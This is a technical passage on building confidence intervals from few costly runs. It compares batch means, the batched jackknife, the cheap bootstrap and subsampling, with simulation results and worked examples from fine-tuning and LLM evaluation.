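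Quantile estimates from small samples can be badly biased. With 20 data points, for instance, the usual estimate of the 0.95-quantile is the second-largest value. Nakayama simulated a project of 15 activities with random durations and estimated the 0.95-quantile of the total completion time, which is 15.35. He repeated each experiment 10,000 times, aiming for 90% coverage. With 400 simulated projects, the results were:

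| Method | Coverage with 10 batches of 40 | Coverage with 20 batches of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Batch means | 67.9% | 26.5% |
| Hybrid | 86.2% | 82.1% |
| Sectioning | 89.3% | 87.6% |

With 20 batches, the average of the batch estimates was 6.7% too low, an error of about 1.03. The average half-length was only 0.73, so a typical interval ended below the true value. The full-data estimate was only 0.35% too low. The hybrid has the same centre as sectioning, so its lower coverage comes entirely from its shorter length. With 6,400 simulated projects and 20 batches, coverage was 84.1% for batch means and 90.1% for sectioning. Nakayama recommends ten batches, the bottom of Schmeiser's range, because larger batches have less bias and give results that are closer to normally distributed.

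The ordinary jackknife fails on quantiles for a different reason, and more data doesn't help. If the median of 1,000 values is defined as the 500th smallest, deleting any of the lowest 500 makes the old 501st value the new median, and deleting any other value leaves the median unchanged. The thousand recomputed medians therefore take only two values, so the estimated variance depends entirely on the gap between two neighbouring data points, which could be unusually wide or narrow by chance.

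Martin (1990), in *On using the jackknife to estimate quantile variance*, showed that in large samples the ratio of the estimated variance to the true variance keeps varying at random, following a Weibull distribution with parameters 1 and ½, instead of converging to 1. The estimated standard error is therefore less than 70% of the true one in half of all samples. A nominal 95% interval that used this standard error with the multiplier 1.96 would cover the true quantile only about 69% of the time, however large the sample.

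Deleting more points at a time solves the problem. Shao and Wu (1989), in *A General Theory for Jackknife Variance Estimation*, showed that the jackknife variance becomes reliable for quantiles if the number of deleted points grows fast enough with the sample. A batched jackknife with a few large batches deletes many points at once. Suppose the 1,000 values are in ten batches of 100, and one batch contains 45 of the lowest 500 values and 55 of the highest 500. Deleting it leaves 455 low values and 445 high ones, so the median moves down by about five places. The size of the move now depends on several gaps between neighboring values and on how unevenly the batch was split, which is the sampling variation the analyst wants to measure. As the sample grows with the number of batches fixed, the moves span more gaps, and the size of any single gap has less effect.

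If the analyst instead keeps increasing the number of batches, the batches shrink towards single points and the original problem returns. Lam therefore warns against using the batched jackknife for quantiles when there are many batches. The classical version's bias correction is also less reliable for quantiles. With n values, the usual estimate of the p-quantile is the value whose rank is np rounded up. The bias depends partly on this rounding, so the constant b differs between the full data and the data without one batch.

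### Coverage and the number of batches

The coverage of all these methods approaches the nominal level as the amount of data grows. In *Higher-Order Coverage Errors of Batching Methods via Edgeworth Expansions on t-Statistics*, He and Lam (2021) compared the coverage errors that remain with finite data for batch means, sectioning, the hybrid and the classical batched jackknife, which they call the sectioned jackknife. For smooth functions of averages and at least four batches, they proved that each method's coverage error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of data points per batch. The constant of proportionality differs between methods and depends on the statistic, the distribution of the data, the number of batches and the nominal coverage. No method has the smallest constant in every problem.

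In one of their examples the data are normal with mean μ = 0 and variance 1, and the target is μ + μ². Squaring creates the bias, because the square of a noisy average is too high on average. He and Lam estimated the constants by simulation. For 1,000 data points and a nominal coverage of 95%, their estimates imply the following coverage:

| Number of batches | Batch means | Sectioning | Classical batched jackknife |
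|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94.96% | 94.89% | 94.86% |
| 7 | 94.98% | 94.87% | 94.82% |
| 10 | 94.89% | 94.89% | 94.79% |
| 20 | 93.3% | 95.1% | 94.8% |
| 30 | 89.5% | 95.4% | 94.7% |

Using more batches doesn't steadily improve or worsen coverage. With batch means, coverage improves slightly between five and seven batches and then deteriorates quickly. Sectioning intervals cover too rarely with few batches and too often with more. The jackknife's coverage slowly worsens as batches are added in this example, but in another example, with three variables and a nominal coverage of 80%, its coverage error shrinks between five and seven batches.

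Batch means has the best coverage in the top rows of the table and by far the worst in the bottom row, where bias explains the poor result. In a second version of the experiment, He and Lam kept 30 data points in each batch and added more batches, so the total amount of data grew. The bias of each batch result therefore stays at 1/30. With five batches, the standard error of their average is about 0.08, more than twice the bias. With 30 batches, the standard error is also 1/30, so the interval is short and its centre is off by one standard error. Its coverage was about 70% when the nominal level was 80%.

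He and Lam proved that if the batch results are biased, the coverage of batch means falls to zero as the number of batches grows without limit at a fixed batch size. Under the same conditions, the coverage of sectioning converges to a level that generally differs from the nominal one, because its interval is centred correctly but its estimate of the spread is wrong. The classical batched jackknife reaches the nominal level. It also had the smallest coverage error in all three of their simulated examples when there were many batches.

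An evaluator who pays for every batch will rarely have that many. With five to ten batches and 1,000 data points, every coverage figure in the table is within about a quarter of a percentage point of 95%, so coverage gives little reason to prefer one method. The differences matter more with 100 data points, where the same constants imply errors ten times as large. With ten batches, coverage would then be about 94% for batch means and 93% for the jackknife. These two figures are rough because the approximation is less accurate when a batch contains only ten points.

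## The cheap bootstrap

The cheap bootstrap runs the procedure once on all the data and then on a few resamples of the same size, whereas batch means and the batched jackknife run it on only part of the data each time. Lam (2022), in *A Cheap Bootstrap Method for Fast Inference*, proved that in large samples the cheap bootstrap interval has the right coverage with any number of resamples, even one. Using fewer resamples makes the interval longer.

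### The method

The cheap bootstrap takes four steps:

1. Run the procedure on the full data to get the estimate ψ̂.
2. Draw B resamples and run the procedure on each. Call the results ψ*₁, …, ψ*_B.
3. Calculate the average squared distance of these results from the full-data estimate, S² = (1/B) × Σ(ψ*_b − ψ̂)².
4. Report ψ̂ ± t × S, where t is the critical value for B degrees of freedom.

This takes K = B + 1 runs. The distances are measured from ψ̂ rather than from the average of the resample results, so the analyst doesn't lose a degree of freedom by estimating a centre. Six runs therefore give five degrees of freedom, the same number as batch means. The next section explains why the two methods match.

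The cheap bootstrap uses S directly as its estimate of the standard error, because a resample is as large as the original data set and its result varies about as much as the full-data estimate does. Batch means has to divide its standard deviation by √K because each batch contains only a fraction of the data, so its result varies much more than the full-data estimate.

In the invented data, a resample consists of twelve scenarios drawn with replacement, each with all five of its runs. Some scenarios appear more than once, and on average about a third don't appear. Suppose five resamples contain 12, 23, 16, 25 and 20 violations out of 60. The full data contain 18, so the distances are −6, 5, −2, 7 and 2. Their squares average 23.6, and the square root of that is S, 4.86 violations, or 0.081 as a rate. With five degrees of freedom, t is 2.571, so the interval is 0.30 ± 0.21, from 0.09 to 0.51.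 Batch means gave a similar interval, 0.30 ± 0.22.

There is no reason to stop at five resamples here, since recomputing a violation rate takes almost no compute. With unlimited resamples, S would settle at 0.096 and the multiplier at 1.96, giving 0.30 ± 0.19. This interval is too short because the t critical value in the cheap bootstrap corrects for having few resamples, not for having only twelve scenarios. For twelve normally distributed data points, the interval from unlimited resamples would cover the target only about 91% of the time.

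### Why one resample is enough

The evaluator wants to know how far the estimate is from the target, ψ̂ − ψ, but can observe only how far a resample result is from the estimate, ψ* − ψ̂. Every ordinary bootstrap relies on the fact that, in large samples, both differences are approximately normal with mean zero and the same unknown standard deviation, σ/√n.

Lam's method also relies on the two errors being approximately independent. Even if the full-data estimate is much too high, the difference between the resample result and that estimate has approximately the same normal distribution as if the estimate were exactly right, because the normal approximation holds for nearly every data set the evaluator could have collected.

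The proof makes this precise. Take the probability that the estimate's error is below some number x₀ and the resample's error is below x₁. It equals the average, over all possible data sets, of the product of

- 1 if the estimate's error is below x₀, and 0 otherwise; and
- the probability, given that data set, that the resample's error is below x₁.

In large samples, the probability in the second line approaches the same normal probability for every data set. It can therefore move outside the average, leaving the product of two separate probabilities, which is the definition of independence. The same argument holds with more resamples because the analyst draws them independently of one another.

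Let Z₀, Z₁, …, Z_B be independent standard normal variables. The estimate's error divided by S then behaves like

Z₀ / √((Z₁² + … + Z_B²)/B)

The unknown σ cancels, leaving a ratio that by definition has a t distribution with B degrees of freedom. With one resample, the ratio is Z₀/|Z₁|, which lies between −12.706 and 12.706 95% of the time. So 95% of the time, the distance from the original estimate to the target is at most 12.706 times the distance from the original estimate to the resampled one.

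The cheap bootstrap's coverage guarantee requires the same conditions as the ordinary bootstrap's: the estimate's error must be approximately normal, and resampling must reproduce the error's distribution. Lam showed that, for smooth functions of averages, the cheap bootstrap's coverage error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of data points, as it does for the percentile bootstrap.

*Bootstrap in High Dimension with Low Computation* (Lam and Liu, 2023) bounds the cheap bootstrap's coverage error in finite samples. Let E₁ be the largest difference between the probabilities of the estimate's error and those of a normal distribution. Let E₂ be a limit on the corresponding difference for a resample that holds for all but a small fraction β of data sets. With B resamples, coverage differs from the nominal level by at most 2E₁ + 2BE₂ + β. For the percentile bootstrap with unlimited resamples,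 the bound is 2E₁ + 2E₂ + 2β, so the cheap bootstrap's bound with one resample is no larger. The cheap bootstrap's bound grows with B, but this is no reason to prefer fewer resamples, because the paper gives a different bound for large B.

### Other bootstrap intervals with few resamples

RoyChowdhury and Lam (2026), in *Enhancing Statistical-Computational Balance in Uncertainty Quantification of Bagging*, describe the ordinary bootstrap as two successive approximations. The distribution of resample results approximates the distribution of the estimate, and a large number of resamples approximates the distribution of resample results. The cheap bootstrap skips the second approximation. It assumes a normal shape, estimates only the spread, and uses the t critical value to allow for the error in that estimate.

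The percentile bootstrap performs badly with few resamples. With two, its interval can extend at most from the lower result to the higher one. By the same large-sample argument, the target and the two results are like three independent draws from one distribution centred on the estimate, so the target falls between the two results a third of the time. With B resamples, the full range of results covers the target with probability (B − 1)/(B + 1), which reaches 95% only at 39 resamples.

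Lam's first experiment is consistent with this. He drew 100 values from an exponential distribution, estimated its 0.6-quantile (the true value is 0.92), and repeated this 1,000 times. The standard-error bootstrap in the table multiplies the standard deviation of the resample results by 1.96. Average end-to-end interval lengths are in parentheses.

| Resamples | Cheap bootstrap | Percentile bootstrap | Standard-error bootstrap |
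|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% (2.42) | impossible | impossible |
| 2 | 93% (0.95) | 32% (0.14) | 67% (0.38) |
| 5 | 92% (0.63) | 69% (0.29) | 86% (0.47) |
| 10 | 92% (0.53) | 80% (0.37) | 88% (0.46) |
| 50 | 94% (0.50) | 92% (0.44) | 93% (0.48) |

The cheap bootstrap's coverage is slightly below 95% but hardly depends on the number of resamples, so the shortfall probably comes from the small data set. The standard-error bootstrap fails with few resamples mainly because it uses 1.96 instead of a t critical value. With 50 resamples, the two methods are nearly the same.

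Lam and Liu also tried a more computationally demanding regression, with 9,000 coefficients and refits that took about four minutes each. For the three coefficients they examined, the cheap bootstrap's coverage was close to 95% with a single resample. The percentile bootstrap's coverage was only about 80% with ten resamples, which took more than 40 minutes of refitting.

### Length

In large samples, the expected half-length is

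t × c × σ/√n, where c = √(2/B) × Γ((B + 1)/2) / Γ(B/2)

and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. This is the same t × c that gave the lengths for grouped scores earlier, so five resamples have the same factor as six batches, 2.45. Lam calculated the following values for 95% intervals:

| Resamples | Runs, including the full-data run | Expected half-length, in standard errors | Excess over unlimited resamples | Standard deviation of the half-length, relative to its average |
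|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10.14 | 417% | 76% |
| 2 | 3 | 3.81 | 95% | 52% |
| 3 | 4 | 2.93 | 50% | 42% |
| 5 | 6 | 2.45 | 25% | 32% |
| 10 | 11 | 2.17 | 11% | 23% |
| 20 | 21 | 2.06 | 5% | 16% |

A second resample shortens the expected interval by 62%. Going from five resamples to ten shortens it by only 11%, and going from ten to twenty by another 5%. The theorem holds with one resample, but the interval is then usually too wide to support a decision. If the evaluator of the invented data had drawn only the resample with 12 violations, the interval would have been 0.30 ± 1.27, which contains every possible rate. The resample with 20 violations would have given 0.30 ± 0.42. A resample with exactly 18 would have given an interval of zero length, a problem discussed in the section on binary scores.

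Because of this variation, two analysts with the same data and different random seeds will also report different intervals. *Cheap subsampling bootstrap confidence intervals with applications to longitudinal causal inference* (Ohlendorff, Munch and colleagues, 2025) examined this dependence on the seed using data from 8,652 patients in a diabetes trial. The intervals changed little after ten resamples, but it took about 25 to remove much of the dependence. An evaluator should fix the seed before the first run, because an interval chosen as the shortest from several sets of resamples no longer has 95% coverage.

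### Resampling a fine-tuning set

The developer with 600 fine-tuning examples would fine-tune one model on the original set and five more on resamples of 600, then test all six. Suppose the first model succeeds in 38% of attempts and the others in 32%, 40%, 35%, 38% and 43%. Suppose also that each model makes enough attempts that chance in the tests hardly matters. S is then 3.8 percentage points and the interval is 38% ± 10 points. The six runs cost $6,000 at the prices assumed earlier, while a percentile bootstrap with 1,000 resamples would cost $1 million.

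The interval is centred on the full-data result, so it avoids the ten-point error that batch means made in this example by training on batches of 100. Resampling has a milder version of the same problem, because a resample of 600 contains only about 380 different examples and the rest are copies. If the copies add nothing to training, the success rate of 0.40 − 12/n assumed earlier gives an average of 36.8% for the resampled models, compared with 38% for the original. This shift doesn't move the centre of the interval, but it adds to the distances between the resampled results and the original, which lengthens the interval by about 4%. The cheap bootstrap costs $6,000, compared with $5,400 for the K-run batched jackknife, whose runs use fewer examples.

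Duplicate examples in a resample can do more damage when the procedure splits the data into training and validation sets. Many fine-tuning pipelines do this to decide when to stop, and a prompt search may do it to choose between prompts. If one copy of an example goes into training and another into validation, memorization raises the validation score. Ohlendorff and colleagues showed this with 1,000 simulated data points and two models, a random forest that severely overfitted and a logistic regression of the correct form. They measured AUC, which is how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones (50% is chance). In cross-validation on a resample, the forest scored 64.8% and the logistic regression 56.9%. When they instead drew 632 points without replacement, theforest scored 55.1% and the logistic regression 56.1%.

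The cheap bootstrap had poor coverage when the procedure used cross-validation to choose between models, and more resamples made it worse. Resampling duplicates examples, so copies of the same example can leak across a cross-validation split. With few resamples, the large critical value probably widens the interval enough to hide the resulting error. An evaluator can prevent the leak by keeping all copies of an example on the same side of every split, but this requires access to the pipeline's internals.

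### Subsampling

Ohlendorff and colleagues avoid copies altogether by drawing m of the n data points without replacement. The interval becomes

ψ̂ ± t × √(m/(n − m)) × S

with t and S as before. The extra factor follows from the variance of an average. The average of a random subset of m points differs from the average of all n with a variance of about σ²(1/m − 1/n), which equals (σ²/n) × (n − m)/m. Multiplying by m/(n − m) turns this into σ²/n, the variance the analyst wants. With half the data the factor is 1, and with 80% of the data it is 2. The proof covers any statistic that behaves in large samples like an average of one contribution per data point, provided that m/n stays below some fixed number less than 1.

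In the simulations without cross-validation, five half-sized subsamples of 1,000 data points gave 94.0% coverage. The intervals were 25% longer than those from a formula for the standard error, exactly as Lam's theory predicts. With 25 subsamples, they were 4% longer. With cross-validation, coverage stayed reasonably close to 95%, but the version that resampled with replacement failed.

Subsampling also saves money in the fine-tuning example: five subsamples of 300 examples bring the total to $4,500 instead of $6,000. But a model trained on 300 examples succeeds 36% of the time on average, two percentage points less than the full model, and this lengthens the interval by about 12%. Subsamples of 480 examples bring the total to $5,400 and lengthen the interval by only about 3%.

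Lam proposed three subsampling versions, all of which draw with replacement at some stage and so can include copies of the same data point. The *m*-out-of-*n* version draws fewer than *n* points for each resample and scales the result. With seven runs, it gives six degrees of freedom. The cheap bag of little bootstraps runs the procedure on one subset of the data and compares that result with results from full-sized resamples of the subset. The run on the subset uses up one degree of freedom, leaving five. The cheap subsampled double bootstrap draws a new subset for each comparison, which takes two runs, so seven runs give only three degrees of freedom. These last two versions make sense only when a run costs much less on a data set with few distinct points.

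### Noisy runs

Lam (2022), in *Cheap Bootstrap for Input Uncertainty Quantification*, adapts the method to case C, in which each result is a noisy average. With R attempts in every test, the errors in large samples are

- for the full-data estimate: σZ₀/√n + τW₀/√R
- for the distance of resample b from it: σZ_b/√n + τW_b/√R − τW₀/√R

The Z terms are noise from the choice of data, the W terms are noise from the attempts, and all of them are independent. But W₀ appears in both lines. If the original model happened to do unusually well in its attempts, the estimate is too high and the resampled models will tend to score below it. This makes the estimate's error and the distances dependent, so their ratio no longer follows a t distribution.

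The remedy is to measure the spread of the resample results around their own average, which removes W₀:

S² = Σ(ψ*_b − average of the ψ*_b)² / (B − 1)

The interval is still centred at the full-data estimate, but t now has B − 1 degrees of freedom. The method needs at least two resamples. With five resamples, the lost degree of freedom makes the multiplier t × c about 7% larger. Coverage is exact in large samples if every model gets the same number of attempts. If the resampled models get fewer attempts than the original, the interval is still valid but longer than necessary. If they get more, the analyst has to multiply the interval's width by the square root of the ratio of resampled to original attempts.

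Lam also worked out a version that keeps the distances from the full-data estimate and works with a single resample. It replaces the t critical value with one large enough for any mixture of the two kinds of noise. The analyst finds this value by simulating normal random numbers, which takes almost no compute.

In the earlier example with 50 attempts per model, the variance was 0.0058, of which the attempts contributed 0.0042. The resample estimates would have an average squared distance of 0.0100 from the full-data estimate, because that measure counts the noise from the attempts twice. Their variance around their own average would be the correct 0.0058, which gives a standard error of 7.6 percentage points. With five resamples, the expected half-length is 2.61 times that, or about 20 percentage points.

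Lam tested both versions on a simulated computer network whose behavior depends on 13 unknown distributions, with 30 to 60 data points for each. He averaged 50 simulation runs for each repetition. The results for nominal 95% intervals over 1,000 experiments were as follows, with average lengths in parentheses:

| Method | 5 resamples or batches | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap bootstrap, spread around the resample average | 95% (2.78) | 95% (2.32) | 95% (2.17) |
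| Cheap bootstrap, spread around the full-data estimate | 96% (2.68) | 96% (2.38) | 96% (2.25) |
| Percentile bootstrap | 62% (1.16) | 77% (1.49) | 85% (1.73) |
| Sectioning | 96% (3.44) | 94% (3.75) | 38% (8.47) |

With 20 batches, sectioning produces very long and unreliable intervals because each batch has at most three data points from each distribution. The cheap bootstrap's main practical advantage over methods that split the data is that an analyst who can do more runs can add resamples without making each one worse. Every resample is the same size as the original dataset, however many there are.

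### Ensembles and whole pipelines

Some procedures, such as bagging, already involve many runs. Bagging trains many models on random subsets of the data and averages their predictions; a random forest does this with decision trees. If the classifier that grades transcripts were an ensemble of 1,500 models, an ordinary bootstrap with 1,000 resamples would require training about 1.5 million models, while the cheap bootstrap with five resamples would require 9,000, including the original ensemble.

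RoyChowdhury and Lam proved that this works if the ensemble is large enough to make the noise from its random subsets negligible. Roughly, the number of models has to grow faster than n/k, where n is the number of data points and k is the size of each subset. In their experiments with random forests and an optimization problem, coverage approached 95% as the data grew, even with very few resamples. The intervals got shorter with more resamples, but most of that shortening had happened by five. When the ensemble was too small, the intervals were too long rather than misleadingly short. They suggest about 0.75n models as a default.

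The proof covers fewer cases than the experiments. It requires k, the number of points used to train each model, to grow more slowly than the fourth root of n, the size of the data set. Ordinary random forests train each tree on a sample about as large as the whole data set, so the proof doesn't cover them. The interval is for the average prediction of a model trained on k points, and it doesn't account for the difference between that average and the truth.

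Resampling can also cover an entire evaluation pipeline built on language models. *Agentic Economic Modeling* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used simulated shoppers to predict how a change to an online store's delivery options would affect customers. The researchers trained a model on human data from 10% of the regions to correct the simulated choices. An interval based only on the simulated choices would have shrunk towards zero length as they generated more, even though the correction depended on a small amount of human data. They therefore repeated the analysis 20 times, resampling the shoppers' profiles and the regions and retraining the correction model each time, and used a t distribution to construct a 95% interval.

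The researchers estimated that the change reduced the share of same-day deliveries in the remaining regions by 0.65 ± 0.10 percentage points. The human experiment there had found a reduction of 0.60 ± 0.09. Under Lam's formula, using five repetitions instead of 20 would require a quarter of the retraining and make an interval about 19% longer on average. But no number of repetitions would have fixed a bad correction model. A second design that the researchers tried gave 0.39 ± 0.09, an interval that excludes the human estimate. Resampling shows how much a result would vary with different data, so it can't detect an error that the model makes in the same way every time.

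An evaluator can sometimes avoid repeating the procedure by working out its influence function, a formula for how the result changes when one data point gets slightly more weight. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do this for the last stage of a prompt search in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. They score each prompt on the search's shortlist using a separate pool of questions, then randomly split the pool in half ten times. In each split, they use one half to set the prompts' weights and the other to measure the weighted average score. The weights depend smoothly on the scores, so calculus gives each question's full effect on the result. They compute the interval from 2,000 random reweightings of these effects, which takes only arithmetic.

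The interval treats the shortlist as fixed, so it omits uncertainty from the search. A developer could include that uncertainty with the cheap bootstrap, running one full search and five more on resampled tasks. The method also depends on the smooth weights. In simulations, coverage was 93.7% to 96.0% with smooth weights but fell to 89.8% when the evaluator picked the best-scoring prompt and several prompts were nearly tied. In the main experiments, a prompt that scored five percentage points higher than another got only about 5% more weight. The interval therefore describes something close to the shortlist's average performance, while most developers would release the best-scoring prompt.

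## Which interval is shortest for a given number of runs

An evaluator limited to six runs could use batch means, the batched jackknife or the cheap bootstrap. He and Lam proved in 2024 that in large samples these methods give intervals of the same average length, and that no other interval in a broad class is shorter. In *Optimal Batching Under Computation Budget* (2023), they had already established much of this for methods that split the data into batches. The proof relies on several assumptions, and the lengths can differ when any of them fails.

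### What the theorem assumes

In the theorem, the number of runs, K, stays fixed while the amount of data, n, grows without limit. K includes the run on the full data if the method needs one, so six runs allow six batches but only five resamples. (The conference paper counted K resamples on top of the full-data run, which gave the cheap bootstrap one more run than batch means.) The theorem compares methods at the same K, so it can't be used to decide whether a seventh run is worth its cost.

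In large samples, the K results must be jointly normal and centred on the target. Their variances and covariances must follow a known pattern, multiplied by a single unknown number, σ²/n, which is the variance of the full-data estimate. For runs on parts of the data, the pattern depends only on how much data each run uses and how much it shares with the others. If run i uses a fraction γᵢ of the data and shares a fraction βᵢⱼ with run j, then in units of σ²/n

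variance of result i = 1/γᵢ

covariance of results i and j = βᵢⱼ/(γᵢγⱼ)

A resample result has a variance of 2 in these units, because resampling adds an independent error as large as the estimate's own. With six runs, the patterns are:

| Method | Variance of each result | Covariance of two results | Smallest variance of any weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch means | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Batched jackknife, K-run version | 1.2 | 0.96 | 1 |
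| Cheap bootstrap | 1 for the full data, 2 for each resample | 1 | 1 |

The last column turns out to decide which methods tie.

He and Lam compare only homogeneous intervals. If every result rises by 0.1, both ends of the interval rise by 0.1, and if every result doubles, both ends double. The ends must also change continuously with the results. These conditions prevent the analyst from using outside knowledge. Without the condition on shifts, an interval containing only zero would qualify, and no other interval could do better when the target was zero. The condition on scale excludes the textbook interval that uses a known σ.

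Extra knowledge can shorten an interval, as the section on binary scores discusses. For example, *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses how often repeated attempts at the same task give different results, and one of its designs narrowed the average interval in 15 of 16 tests on a coding benchmark.

The intervals must also be unbiased, meaning that a 95% interval contains the target at least 95% of the time and any particular wrong value at most 95% of the time. The wrong values here are a fixed number of standard errors from the target, because with enough data any reasonable interval excludes a value at a fixed distance. This sense of "unbiased" is unrelated to the bias of estimates from small batches.

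The condition is necessary because, without it, no single interval is shortest for every guess an evaluator might make about the target. Suppose an evaluator knows the standard error and guesses in advance that the violation rate is 0.30. The evaluator takes the estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors and, if necessary, extends the interval to include 0.30. This interval still covers the target at least 95% of the time, because it can miss only by stopping short of the target on the side away from the guess. On average, it is 15% shorter than the ordinary interval if the guess is right and 20% longer if the guess is wrong by three standard errors. It is biased because it always contains 0.30, even when 0.30 is wrong.

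The uniformly most accurate unbiased interval is less likely to contain any given wrong value than other unbiased intervals are, or at least no more likely. That chance can still be high. With six runs, a 95% t interval contains a value three standard errors from the target about a third of the time, compared with 15% if the evaluator knew the true spread.

### Why the best interval is a t interval

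The proof turns the problem of choosing an interval into one that statisticians had already solved, that of choosing a test.

1. Take the distances of the K results from the target and multiply them by √n. In large samples these distances behave like normal data with mean zero and the covariance pattern described above. Because the interval is homogeneous, the chance that it contains a value δ/√n away from the target equals the chance that the same formula, applied to the distances, gives an interval containing δ.
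2. By the same shifting argument, an interval from data with mean zero contains δ as often as an interval from data with mean −δ contains zero. An interval's chance of containing each wrong value therefore equals the chance that a certain test fails to reject a false hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the mean is zero, and the test rejects it when the interval excludes zero.
3. For independent normal data with the same unknown mean and variance, a textbook theorem shows that the t test is the best unbiased test. It rejects each false hypothesis at least as often as any other unbiased test does. He and Lam extended this to correlated data with a known pattern. Their t test uses the weighted average with the smallest variance and allows for the correlations when it measures the spread.
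4. The interval that corresponds to the best test is the uniformly most accurate one, and it is also the shortest on average.

The last step uses the identity

expected length = ∫ P(interval contains x) dx

If the number line is divided into steps of 0.001, an interval's length is roughly 0.001 times the number of steps inside it. Its average length is therefore roughly 0.001 times the sum, over all steps, of the chance that the interval contains that step. The t interval has the smallest chance of containing each wrong value, so it has the shortest average length. The target is a single point, so its contribution to the sum vanishes as the steps shrink.

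By the early 1960s, statisticians already had the identity that links accuracy to length and used it to design intervals like the one that stretches to include a guess. He and Lam describe the step from accuracy to length as new, as far as they know, but what they added is a version for large samples. Their version also requires uniform integrability, a condition that prevents rare but enormous estimates from dominating the average length.

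### Which methods tie

For any choice of runs, the half-length of the best interval is approximately

t × √v × σ/√n × √(χ²/(K − 1))

Here t is the critical value for K − 1 degrees of freedom, v is the smallest variance in the last column of the table, and χ² is the sum of the squares of K − 1 independent standard normal variables. Only v depends on which data sets the analyst chose.

No choice can bring v below 1. In large samples, each result behaves like a weighted average of one contribution per data point, with weights that add up to 1, and so does a weighted average of several results. The variance of such an average is smallest when every data point has the same weight, as in the full-data estimate, and that variance is 1 in these units.

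Batch means and the batched jackknife reach this minimum with the plain average of their six results, while the cheap bootstrap puts all the weight on the full-data run. In each case the half-length is

t × σ/√n × √(χ²/(K − 1))

With six runs, the half-length averages 2.45 standard errors, as in the earlier tables for batches and resamples. He and Lam's statement of this result omits the factor t. In large samples, the centres of the methods' intervals also differ by much less than the standard error, and their half-lengths vary equally from study to study.

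Some similar methods give longer intervals for the same number of runs. If an analyst spends all six runs on resamples and omits the full-data run, the average of the results has a variance of 7/6, and the best interval is 8% longer than with one full-data run and five resamples. Sectioning and the classical batched jackknife both include a full-data run, but in large samples its result matches the average of the other results. The run therefore adds no information about the spread, which is why these methods had one degree of freedom fewer for the same budget in the earlier comparison.

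The intervals tie in average length, but those from a single data set can differ considerably. Pairing neighbouring scenarios in the invented data produces six batches with violation rates of 0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Batch means then gives 0.30 ± 0.29, whereas the cheap bootstrap with five resamples gave 0.30 ± 0.21. Most of this difference is due to chance, because both half-lengths would average roughly 0.24 over other pairings and resamples.

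An evaluator shouldn't try both methods and report the shorter interval. In large samples the two estimates of the spread are independent, so the smaller one is more likely to be too small. The shorter interval would have about 91.5% coverage instead of 95%, and the evaluator would have paid for both sets of runs.

### Unequal and overlapping batches

Batches don't have to be the same size. If batch j contains a fraction γⱼ of the data, the best interval is centred at the weighted average ψ̄ = Σγⱼψⱼ, and its half-length is

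t × √(Σγⱼ(ψⱼ − ψ̄)²/(K − 1))

This becomes the ordinary batch means formula when every γⱼ is 1/K. In large samples, the expected length is the same for any set of batch sizes, so splitting the data unevenly doesn't make the interval longer on average. Very small batches still cause the bias described earlier.

The cheap bootstrap has a similar generalisation, in which the analyst gives the data points random weights instead of drawing resamples. The weights must add up to 1 and treat all points alike. The analyst divides the measured spread by the standard deviation of n times a weight. This standard deviation is close to 1 for ordinary resampling. The same formula gives the factor √(m/(n − m)) in the subsampling method of Ohlendorff and colleagues, where m points get a weight of 1/m and the rest get zero. If the training procedure accepts weights, a developer could also keep every example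 in every run by using weights that are never zero.

Su, Pasupathy and colleagues (2023), in *Overlapping Batch Confidence Intervals on Statistical Functionals Constructed from Time Series*, developed a method for data recorded in sequence, where neighbouring observations depend on one another. It divides the sequence into long, overlapping batches and compares their results with the full-data result. In their experiments, large overlapping batches often gave much better intervals than subsampling or the ordinary bootstrap, though they do not fully understand why. Jeon, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification using Simulation Output*, also recommend batching for dependent data. They argue that it keeps the bootstrap's main theoretical advantages if the analyst chooses the number and overlap of batches well.

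He and Lam tested this scheme with each batch containing 30% of the data. With six runs and 3,000 data points, one run uses all the data and five use batches of 900, each starting 525 points after the previous one. Su and colleagues' formula averages the squared distances of the five batch results from the full-data result, with the same correction as for subsampling. Because neighbouring batches share data, these distances are correlated and contain less information than five independent ones. A standard approximation gives them about 3.4 degrees of freedom instead of five. With 17 runs, the 16 overlapping batches have only about 3.9. Su and colleagues use their own critical values to account for this, so their interval has the right coverage but is longer than necessary.

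He and Lam's new formula accounts for the known correlations and recovers all K − 1 degrees of freedom. Overlapping batches are part of the tie only when this formula is used, although the notation in He and Lam's corollary refers to the older formula.

### How the intervals compare in simulations

He and Lam simulated five of the intervals at a nominal coverage of 90%. They didn't simulate the batched jackknife, so only the proof supports its place in the tie. In one experiment they estimated the 0.7-quantile of a lognormal distribution, which is skewed to the right, from 3,000 data points and repeated this 100,000 times. In another they fitted a logistic regression with ten coefficients to 500,000 data points, repeated this 4,000 times and averaged the results over the coefficients. The table gives coverage, with average half-lengths in parentheses. In the row for unequal batches, the largest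 batch was K times the size of the smallest.

| Interval | Quantile, 6 runs | Quantile, 17 runs | Regression, 6 runs | Regression, 17 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch means | 90.0% (0.078) | 90.0% (0.070) | 89.5% (0.108) | 85.8% (0.092) |
| Unequal batches | 90.0% (0.078) | 90.0% (0.070) | 89.3% (0.107) | 84.5% (0.089) |
| Cheap bootstrap | 89.4% (0.078) | 89.9% (0.071) | 90.1% (0.111) | 89.7% (0.099) |
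| Overlapping batches, new formula | 90.5% (0.082) | 91.3% (0.075) | 89.7% (0.110) | 89.6% (0.099) |
| Overlapping batches, Su and colleagues | 90.7% (0.086) | 90.3% (0.079) | 90.5% (0.121) | 89.8% (0.111) |

The quantile experiment agrees closely with the theorem. For this distribution and sample size, the large-sample formula gives half-lengths of 0.078 with six runs and 0.070 with 17, and batch means achieved exactly these. Su and colleagues' interval was 10% longer than batch means with six runs and 13% longer with 17. The new overlapping formula's intervals were 5% to 7% longer than those of batch means, which is worse than the theorem implies. He and Lam attribute this to errors that disappear with more data, which would also explain why the formula's coverage was above 90%.

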